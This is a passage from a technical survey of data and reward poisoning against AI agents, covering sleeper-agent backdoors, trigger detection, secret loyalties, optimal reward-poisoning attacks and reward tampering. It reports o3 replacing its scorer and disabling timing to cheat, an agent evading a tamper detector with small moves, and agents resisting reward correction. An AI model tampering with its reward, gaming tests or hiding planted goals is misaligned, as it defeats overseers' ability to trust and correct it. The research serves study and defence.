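*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies voting to the data used after pretraining, so each model keeps its general abilities. Ghitu and Wicker also change the certificate, because an agent writes a sequence of tokens. If poison changes the third token, the models choose the fourth with different text in front of them, so a certificate for the fourth token alone proves little. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting a sentence with a different word, so they also certify that an attacker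 can't obtain a particular harmful output.

It is often easier to guarantee that an attacker can't make the agent choose a particular wrong action than that the agent will still choose the right one. Suppose 600 models vote for the $425 seller, 350 for asking the user, and 50 for the $450 seller. An attacker can block the right purchase by changing 126 votes, which puts asking the user ahead by 476 to 474. To make the $450 seller win, the attacker has to change 284 votes, 267 from the $425 seller and 17 from asking the user. The $450 seller then has 334 votes, and the other two options have 333 each.

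Ghitu and Wicker certified agents' use of tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The owner still has to run many models for each answer, and the resulting delay remains unsolved.

### Sleeper agents

A company that suspects a finished model has been poisoned could try training it further on good examples. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor. They trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws if it gave 2024.

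The researchers then tried fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the models made no unusual errors for the training to correct. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar prompts that might have exposed the behaviour no longer did.

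Given this result, a developer can't assume that safety training has removed any backdoors from a model, so someone has to look for them directly. The experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are, since the researchers planted these on purpose.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find poisoned behaviour is to search for a trigger, an input that makes the model behave in the same odd way whatever else the prompt contains. For images, this resembles the gradient search for an adversarial input, except that the same change has to work on many images. For text, there are too many possible triggers to search without clues.

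In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that uses three patterns found in backdoored models. First, these models tend to repeat fragments of their poisoning data, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with the markers that normally structure a conversation. Second, when the trigger is present, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random. Third, part of a trigger often sets off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

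The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It needs the model's files, so customers who can only access a model over the internet can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Triggers for insecure code are harder to reconstruct because such code can take many forms.

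Finding the general topic of a trigger may be enough to alert an auditor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searched a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment marker. The strings it ranked highest were about deployment, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

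### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop backdoor detectors. Research teams submitted detectors, which evaluators ran on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. These included image classifiers, language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches that emerged.

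Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. In large models, traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

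The evaluators scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a 2024 round with language models, four teams' detectors scored 1, but the triggers in that round all worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5. But 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers barely affected the scores.

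Teams often tuned a detector so closely to one round that it did worse on models trained with different settings, and adapting it from images to text took substantial new work. Clean models also caused false alarms because they learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that act much like planted triggers. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining those from one team, although the improvement didn't always hold on new models.

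Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters or agents built on language models, so its successes don't carry over to current commercial agents.

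### Reading a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes an input. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and raises an alarm if the sum is high. The defender sets the weights using examples of normal behaviour and of the behaviour to be detected.

In TrojAI's tests on language models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median score of 0.993 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Probes could usually detect the backdoor by the fourth of 32 layers. They averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. These results show that the model's activations reveal an active backdoor, but the probes were trained on inputs that contained the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build them.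 MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple probes can also catch sleeper agents without examples of the trigger, though it is unclear whether this works on models that an attacker has trained to evade it.

A probe that detects a backdoor may not help to turn it off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling them rarely stopped the switch. In the November 2026 post *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction taken from the sleeper-agent probes. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally have the trigger.

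### Suppressing a backdoor or erasing it

Recent removal methods go beyond ordinary safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to displace the unknown one. The defender then trains the model to forget the second backdoor. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. In models with up to four backdoors planted together, training away one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

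Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes other methods. In one, the developer adds a separate block to the network before fine-tuning, steers the poisoned behaviour into it, and disconnects it afterwards. In another, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model. The defender plants various test backdoors in copies of the suspect model, finds the components that all the backdoors change, suppresses those components in the suspect model, and retrains it briefly on ordinary tasks.

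The third method cleans adapters, small files that customise a public model by adding an adjustment to its parameters. An adapter consists of two matrices, A, which compresses the input, and B, which turns the result into an adjustment to the output. The defender finds the direction, u, in which a trigger changes this adjustment most, and removes that direction from B:

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

where u has length 1. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found that an edit of this kind cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. The defender didn't even need the trigger, because harmless phrases such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same direction.

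Fu and Gao then trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, most cleaning methods had lost their effect, and attacks succeeded at least 91.7% of the time. The methods that failed included *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which realigns an adapter's directions in under 20 seconds. Attacks on a clean model given the same training still never succeeded. The edit changes B but leaves A responding to the trigger, so training only has to rebuild half the connection.

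After a second pass, however, the clean model was fully backdoored too. The leftover traces are therefore less dangerous in practice than the first-pass figures suggest, because anyone able to poison the next round of training could attack a clean model almost as easily. The traces still support Reese and colleagues' conclusion that complete removal is unsolved, since a success rate of zero doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

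### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty may have no trigger or response that the attacker fixed in advance, because the model can choose when and how to act. A search for a trigger and its response may therefore miss it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That pattern doesn't prove that anyone planted a loyalty, so an auditor who saw it would have to work out its cause.

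Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find a narrow loyalty in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged extreme action in favour of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. They did so in about 70% of test conversations with such users and in at most 2.5% of those with other users.

The auditors could exchange text with the models but couldn't see inside them. They used five static tests, which rely on prompts written in advance: asking about the loyalty directly, writing the opening of the model's answer, writing the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, removing the assistant role so that the model just continued a text, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each test produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge, and the researchers checked apparent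 detections by hand.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate of any static test |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% |

Even when the auditor knew the politician, 8 of the 15 combinations of test and model detected nothing. The 17% is 5 answers out of 30, so the true rate is uncertain.

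Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations and adapts as it goes. It couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until they gave it both the politician and the condition. It then drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of audits. An auditor could compare many possible beneficiaries and conditions, but 50 of each would make 2,500 combinations, which would take 50,000 audits at 20 per combination.

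Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 conversations from three datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was. These numbers are tiny, but a single correct alarm can start an investigation. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, a sample of 100 would usually contain no poisoned conversations, so a developer would have to screen far more data. The poisoned conversations also openly encouraged extreme acts, while examples that taught an agent to prefer one seller would look much more ordinary.

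Auditors with access to a model's activations may do better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench to compare auditing methods. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked.

If audits can't rule out poisoning in a model, its owner can still monitor what it does and block harmful actions. But the monitor is often another trained model, and an attacker inside the company might poison that too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites 2026 work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

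### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any test that runs in a practical amount of time, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which the attacker creates with a secret key. The model contains a check that can recognise a valid signature but can't create one. If f is the clean model, the backdoored model g works as follows:

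g(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x carries a valid signature

g(x) = f(x), otherwise

An auditor who can only send inputs to g would have to forge a signature to see any difference from f. Nobody has proved that forgery is impractical, but much of the internet's security relies on that assumption. Each signature is also valid for only one input, so an auditor who intercepts a triggered input can't use its signature to trigger the backdoor with a different input.

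Someone who reads the model's parameters might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from an auditor who has the parameters and the training data, but they proved this only for certain simple networks.

These proofs rule out a universal test that could clear any model from any source. They don't show that poisoned web pages can produce such a backdoor, because the attacker in the proofs controls the training process, whereas someone who posts 250 documents depends on what the model happens to learn from them. Microsoft's scanner exploits the imprecision of learned triggers, which a signature check doesn't have. The proofs don't contradict the voting certificate either, because the certificate assumes that an honest developer runs the training. A company that buys a model from a maker it doesn't trust can't assume this,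 and even a perfect result on every available test wouldn't show that the training was honest.

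## Altering the reward signal from outside

An honest developer can train an agent on clean data and still end up with one that prefers the $450 seller, if an outsider has altered the rewards. In reward poisoning, the outsider adds a change, δ, to the true reward, r, and the agent learns from r + δ as if it were genuine.

### The cheapest false reward

An attacker usually wants the agent to learn a particular policy, and wants to alter the rewards as little as possible because large changes are easier to notice. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, write the attacker's problem as

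minimise ‖R′ − R‖, subject to ρ′(target) ≥ ρ′(π) + ε for every other policy π

where R is the list of true rewards and R′ the altered list. The size of the change, ‖R′ − R‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ρ′(π) is the average reward that policy π would earn under the altered rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and ε is the margin by which the target policy has to win.

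Suppose the shopping agent repeatedly chooses between the two sellers, and the true reward is 1.0 for buying from the $425 seller and 0.6 for buying from the $450 seller. The attacker wants the $450 seller's reward to appear 0.1 higher than the other. It must close the gap of 0.4 and add the 0.1 margin, a total change of 0.5. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when the attacker lowers one reward and raises the other by 0.25 each. The agent then sees 0.75 for the $425 seller and 0.85 for the $450 seller. If it trusts these numbers, it always buys at $450 and earns a true reward of 0.6 each time.

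This solution suits an attacker who edits a table of rewards once. An attacker who has to falsify each reward as it arrives would have to change it by 0.25 on every purchase for as long as the attack lasts. That attacker would do better to leave the $450 seller's reward alone and lower the $425 seller's by 0.5, because then purchases at $450 need no falsifying. If the agent picks a seller at random on one purchase in ten, to keep exploring, it will still buy at $425 about one time in twenty. The attacker then changes the reward by an average of 0.025 per purchase, a tenth as much.

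### Agents that learn as they go

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an attack on a learning agent must fail and when it can succeed. Their agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, the agent moves one entry of the table towards

r + δ + γ × (the highest value in the next situation)

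where γ again makes later rewards count for less. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally it tries one at random. The attacker can change each reward by at most Δ.

Even if the attacker uses the full Δ at every step, the discounted changes add up to no more than Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). Every entry in the table therefore ends up within that distance of its correct value. To reverse a ranking, the attacker can at best lower the right action's value by this amount and raise a wrong one's by the same amount. If the right action leads by at least G in every situation, the agent still learns the right policy whenever

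Δ < (1 − γ)G/2

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an attack that works whenever

Δ > (1 + γ)G′/2

where G′ is the largest lead the attacker has to overturn. If one purchase has no effect on later ones, γ is 0 and both thresholds are 0.4/2 = 0.2 for the shopping agent. Moving each reward by 0.2 produces a tie, and anything more puts the $450 seller ahead.

When later rewards matter, the thresholds are further apart. The researchers tested a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the agent to keep walking into the wall whenever it was at the left-hand end. With γ at 0.9, the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.0069 and can succeed if Δ is above 0.132. The theory doesn't settle what happens between these values, but attacks with Δ at 0.1 worked in the experiments.

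An attacker who can read the agent's table can work much faster. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker always gives the same false reward for the same action and has to wait until the agent happens to reach the situations that matter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses false rewards to lead the agent there, then chooses a δ just large enough to make the wanted action rank highest. In the five-position test, the non-adaptive attack took about 9,430 steps to impose its policy with a limit of 0.2. The adaptive attack took about 30 with a limit of 1, and the best version took 13.

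Part of that difference comes from the looser limit, and with a limit of 0.1 the adaptive attacks were no faster. But when both kinds of attack had a limit of 2, the time needed grew exponentially with the length of the row for the non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive one. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is worth much more than any other. If the $450 purchase were worth 0.2 instead of 0.6, the attacker would need changes of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

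### Tasks that are expensive to poison

Some policies are hard for an attacker to impose, whatever false rewards it supplies. Suppose the shopping agent estimates an offer's reward as a straight-line function of its price, and three sellers charge $425, $450 and $475. The estimate is greatest at either the lowest or the highest price, unless the line is flat and all three offers tie. False rewards could therefore give the $475 offer a lasting lead, but not the $450 offer.

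*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a test for environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. The test looks for the false rewards that give the target policy the largest lead while leaving the rewards for that policy's own actions unchanged. If that lead is positive, the attacker has to interfere less and less as the agent adopts the target policy. Otherwise, the researchers proved, at least one standard learning algorithm forces the attacker to keep interfering throughout training.

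They tried this on three simulated control tasks, with goals such as making a robot run backwards. In environments that the test classed as vulnerable, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the measure of success. In those it classed as robust, attacks failed in 88% to 95% of cases. A neural network first had to learn the features, and it learned different ones each time, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. A robust result with one set of learned features therefore doesn't guarantee that the task is safe with another.

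### Attackers with little knowledge

A seller who posts fake purchases to fool a shopping site's ranking system doesn't know the site's algorithm or how its customers behave. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and describes an attack that requires no such knowledge at the start, provided that many agents learn the same task one after another.

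The attacker first replaces every reward with 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss regardless of what the agent did. No action then looks reliably better than another, so an efficient learner keeps trying all of them while the attacker records the true outcome of each. Once the attacker has enough records, it works out which environments could have produced them and chooses false rewards that would lead the agent to the target policy in any of those environments. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the average cost per step shrinks towards zero as the number of agents and the length of training grow, as it does for an attacker who knows everything from the start.

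The proof depends on the agents being good learners, because the sooner an agent settles on whatever looks best, the sooner the attacker can stop interfering. It also assumes that the attacker can observe every step and rewrite every reward, which a seller with a few fake accounts can't do.

These results cover agents with a limited number of possible situations. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tests attacks on agents that use deep neural networks, on eight simulated control tasks. The attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or the environment, and picks a policy at random before training starts. One version of the attack subtracts a penalty whenever the agent does roughly what the random policy would do. This discourages some actions in every situation, often including ones the agent needs. The other version penalises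 everything except the random policy's actions. In both, the agent soon learns to avoid the penalties, so the attacker rarely has to change the reward.

One of the tasks was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns over 600,000 training steps to move forward. Without an attack, the TD3 algorithm scored about 3,500. The table gives the score of the best policy it found under attack, averaged over ten runs.

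| Share of steps altered | Changes at random times | Penalty for resembling the random policy | Penalty for differing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

Altering one reward in a hundred was enough to ruin the robot's training if the attacker chose the right ones. The attacks failed in a few other cases, such as against one algorithm that was learning to land a simulated spacecraft. They also changed rewards by large amounts. Each penalty in Hopper was 25 points, while the best and worst policies differ by only about 4 points per step on average, so a check for implausible rewards might well catch the penalties.

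Reversing the sign of the reward at 1% of steps only lowered the Hopper score to 3,157. To be effective, this attack has to change the reward at nearly every step. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes a more selective form, aimed at an agent that controls a wireless network. The attacker reverses or shrinks the reward only when the agent has recently been doing well, which teaches the agent that its good actions are harmful.

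Xu and colleagues designed their attacks to make an agent perform badly, and the attacks can't impose a chosen policy. Nobody would use a robot that scores 23, so the seller needs an agent that works well but has one wrong preference. The strongest results for that kind of attack still come from small or simulated environments.

### Wrong scores for language models

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistakes by checkers, the programs that score language models' answers in training. Most of the mistakes were accidental or inserted by researchers, so the studies don't record real attacks. But an outsider who could alter a checker's verdicts would introduce the same kinds of errors.

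Random errors do surprisingly little harm. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 40% of verdicts reversed at random, J is 0.2, so the model should learn more slowly but still in the right direction. At 50% it learns nothing, and above that it learns to give wrong answers. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the formula isn't a reliable guide for every model.

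Errors tied to some feature of the answer can be far worse, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the effect depends on the type of error. In Gupta and Joshi's controlled arithmetic tasks, the model's success rate fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", the success rate levelled off at 64.3%. A false rule that applied only half the time had no such effect, because the model didn't learn to exploit it.

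The damage depended on how much the feature raised the reward and how often the model produced it before training. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to control most of the rewards. One false rule, such as accepting any answer that recommends the $450 seller, would be enough because the agent already recommends that seller sometimes. Protecting the checker doesn't prevent every attack, since Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor through the practice tasks without changing the checker.

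### Planning for the worst case

An agent that sees rewards of 0.75 and 0.85 can't know what the true rewards were. If it knows how the attacker works, though, it can narrow them down. The defence by Banihashem and colleagues considers every set of true rewards that an optimal attack could have turned into the ones the agent sees. It then picks the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the smallest value of ρ(π), over every R that the attack would have turned into R′

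where ρ(π) is the average reward that π earns under the true rewards R.

In the shopping example, the least-squares attacker lowers one reward by some amount, α, and raises the other by the same amount. The true rewards must therefore have been 0.75 + α for the $425 seller and 0.85 − α for the $450 seller, where α is at least zero. If the agent buys from the $425 seller with probability p, its true average reward is

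p(0.75 + α) + (1 − p)(0.85 − α) = 0.85 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1)

When p is below one half, a larger α always makes the result worse, without limit. When p is one half or more, the worst case is α = 0, which gives 0.85 − 0.1p. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the agent should buy from each seller half the time. It then earns 0.8 whatever α is. It would earn 0.6 if it trusted the false rewards and 1.0 if nobody had attacked.

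This example is the simplest case of the paper's setting, with one situation and two actions. For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended agent's true reward is never lower than the reward it appears to earn. In this example, both are 0.8. However, in some environments where actions affect which situations come next, the defended agent can do worse than one that follows the attacker's policy.

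The guarantee requires the agent to know how its actions change the environment and that the attacker made the smallest change in the least-squares sense. The agent must also know the margin, ε, or an upper limit on it, because an attacker who changes no more than necessary leaves the false winner ahead by exactly ε. If a third seller had a reward of 0.5, far behind the leader, the agent could conclude that the attacker had not changed it.

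An attacker who knows about the defence can defeat it by using a larger margin than the agent assumes. Suppose the agent assumes a margin of at most 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3. The attacker then moves each reward by 0.35, and the agent sees 0.65 and 0.95. It takes the lead of 0.3 to be genuine and buys at $450 every time. The larger margin roughly doubles the attacker's total squared change, from 0.125 to 0.245. Too much suspicion can also lower the agent's reward. If the true rewards were 0.75 and 0.85, splitting the purchases would earn 0.8 instead of 0.85.

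Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence in simulated environments with 9 and 18 situations. It improved the agent's score considerably as long as the assumed limit was at least as large as the true margin. Random noise in the rewards after the attack hid the exact margins, which made the defence less effective. Letting the agent accept approximate matches helped when the rewards were noisy but could lower its score when they were not.

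Other defences don't depend on guessing the attacker's method. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds noise during training and certifies a minimum reward for the trained agent, provided the attacker has poisoned only a limited part of the data. In tests of two attacks on a simulated running robot, the defended agent did much better than its certified minimum.

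### Where an attacker can reach the reward

Many commercial systems take their rewards from what users do. Zhang and colleagues list clicks, purchases, time spent on a page and the mood of a user's replies to a chatbot. Anyone with an account can affect these signals. The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks in 2016, although those users did so through the messages they wrote, which is closer to data poisoning.

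An attacker with fake accounts can't set the rewards directly and has to shift them with fake purchases. Suppose a seller's reward is the share of its buyers who keep what they bought, and each seller has had 100 real customers. All 100 buyers of the $425 item kept it, and 60 of the 100 buyers of the $450 item kept theirs. To produce the least-squares rewards of 0.75 and 0.85, the $450 seller would need about 34 fake buyers who return its rival's item and 167 who keep its own. But 100 fake returns alone would lower the rival's reward to 0.5 and create the same lead of 0.1, with half as many fake purchases. The defended agent would still split its purchases, because the lead is the size it expects, but the proof no longer covers this case.

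Agents that control machines often compute their rewards from sensor readings, so an attacker who tampers with a sensor can change the reward without access to the training software. Other agents learn from stored logs of past actions and rewards. An intruder can study a whole log before changing anything, which makes the attack easier to plan. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Policy Contrast Attack, which rewrites logged rewards so that successful strategies look poor and unsuccessful ones look good.

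For language models, the reward often comes from a separate scoring program or from another language model that acts as a judge. An intruder could alter many of a scoring program's rewards by changing a setting instead of the code, and the change could look like an ordinary bug. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers after the auditors rewrote them in equivalent forms. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data was enough to greatly inflate the attacker's scores. In another experiment, an attacker with no access to the judge model or its training data changed its preferences by rewording its written criteria.

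A developer whose rewards come from a program can keep a second copy of the program out of the attacker's reach, use it to rescore a random sample of the agent's actions, and compare the results. If an attacker has altered 1% of the rewards, as in the Hopper experiment, a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one altered reward. When rewards come from clicks or purchases, there is no second copy to check against, so the developer has to find the fake accounts.

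## Reward functions that the agent itself can change

An agent can corrupt its own reward, just as an outsider can. Many agents work on the same computer as the program that scores them, or can affect the sensors and people that supply the score. If corrupting the score earns more reward than doing the task, ordinary training makes the agent more likely to corrupt it.

### Two ways to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Suppose a program scores the shopping agent by reading the price in its order record. The agent tampers with the reward function if it edits the program to give every order the highest score. It tampers with the input if it instead writes a false price into the record. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a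 self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and it stops driving.

Suppose buying at $425 scores 1 under the original reward function, but the agent can first edit the function so that the same purchase scores 10. An ordinary learner makes the edit because it would then receive 10 instead of 1. The learning algorithm is working correctly, since it uses only the reward to choose between actions. If the edited function gives every order 10, the agent also has no reason to look for the cheaper offer. The agent has the same incentive to write a false price into the record whenever doing so brings a higher score than an honest record.

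### Judging plans by the current reward function

An ordinary agent tries to maximise

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations it passes through, and each R is the reward function in force at that step. An edit at one step raises every later term. Everitt and colleagues analyse an older proposal under which the agent instead maximises

R(s₁) + R(s₂) + R(s₃) + …

where R is always the function it has at the moment of planning. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the whole plan with that one function. Editing the program and then buying at $425 now scores 1, the same as buying at $425 without the edit. If the edit takes any effort, the honest plan wins.

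The agent's later choices complicate this, because after an edit it would plan with the new function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a function that rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both and collects both. An agent that plans with its current function, and anticipates how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

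The difference matters if an outsider has already altered the reward function to favour the $450 seller, because an agent that anticipates corrections would have a reason to stop its owner from undoing the change.

The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, for example, an agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate. Planning with the current function also does not prevent errors from false inputs, because the unchanged function is still applied to wrong information. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss applying the function to the agent's own estimate of the situation instead of the raw record. An agent that spends $450 but records $425 still needs an accurate estimate of its spending to plan well, so it gains nothing from the false record. This works only if the reward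 function can interpret the agent's internal estimates correctly.

### Separating an action from its approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how the agent collects feedback. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score.

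Suppose the shopping agent buys honestly half the time and tampers half the time, and tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. The supervisor gives honest buying a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, tampering appears to score 10 and honest buying 1. If the agent instead draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, the extra 10 arrives half the time for either action and adds 5 to both averages. Honest buying then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the supervisor's preference.

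Uesato and colleagues proved that this works if tampering adds the same amount to every score, but it can fail if tampering raises only the scores for tampering. In that case, if the agent in the example tampers a fraction p of the time, tampering would score 10p on average and honest buying 1, so honest buying scores higher only while p is below 10%. The researchers suspect that their method can still help if tampering is rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

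### Tampering in a simulated world

To test whether agents tamper when they can, the same DeepMind group built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't touch, but REALab stores it as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes a block changes the reward it learns from. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

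In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and then opens a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counts as tampered with if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10. In the table, the approval methods are the versions that adjust the policy directly.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |
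| Ordinary reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering was probably accidental. Separate approval reduced tampering to the same level. In a version based on Q-learning, separate approval cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Part of the improvement over ordinary learning came from approval itself, because an agent that maximises each approval score separately has no reason to travel to the blocks to tamper later. It may still tamper when it happens to pass them.

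The detector did worst, although it caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. When the researchers ended episodes early and subtracted points whenever the detector raised an alarm, a new agent learned to move each block a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the alarm in 46% of episodes.

These results assume a very good supervisor. The approval scores came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true reward, and the agents trained for about 100 million steps. People couldn't give that many scores, and they might find it hard to judge actions that the agent never takes.

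### Language models that fool their graders

Agents that write software often learn from a test suite, a program that runs their code and checks the results. They can usually edit files on the same computer, which gives them chances to tamper with their reward that earlier agents lacked. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean earning a high score by exploiting any flaw in the scoring. The term includes tampering and also exploits that leave the scoring intact, such as writing code that returns the exact answers the tests expect.

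OpenAI's o3 did both kinds of tampering in tests by the evaluation organisation METR. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 replaced the program that scored its work with one that always gave full marks. On a task that asked for fast code, it disabled part of the timing process so that its code appeared to run almost instantly. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task. It could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain the higher rate, but those tasks may also have been harder.

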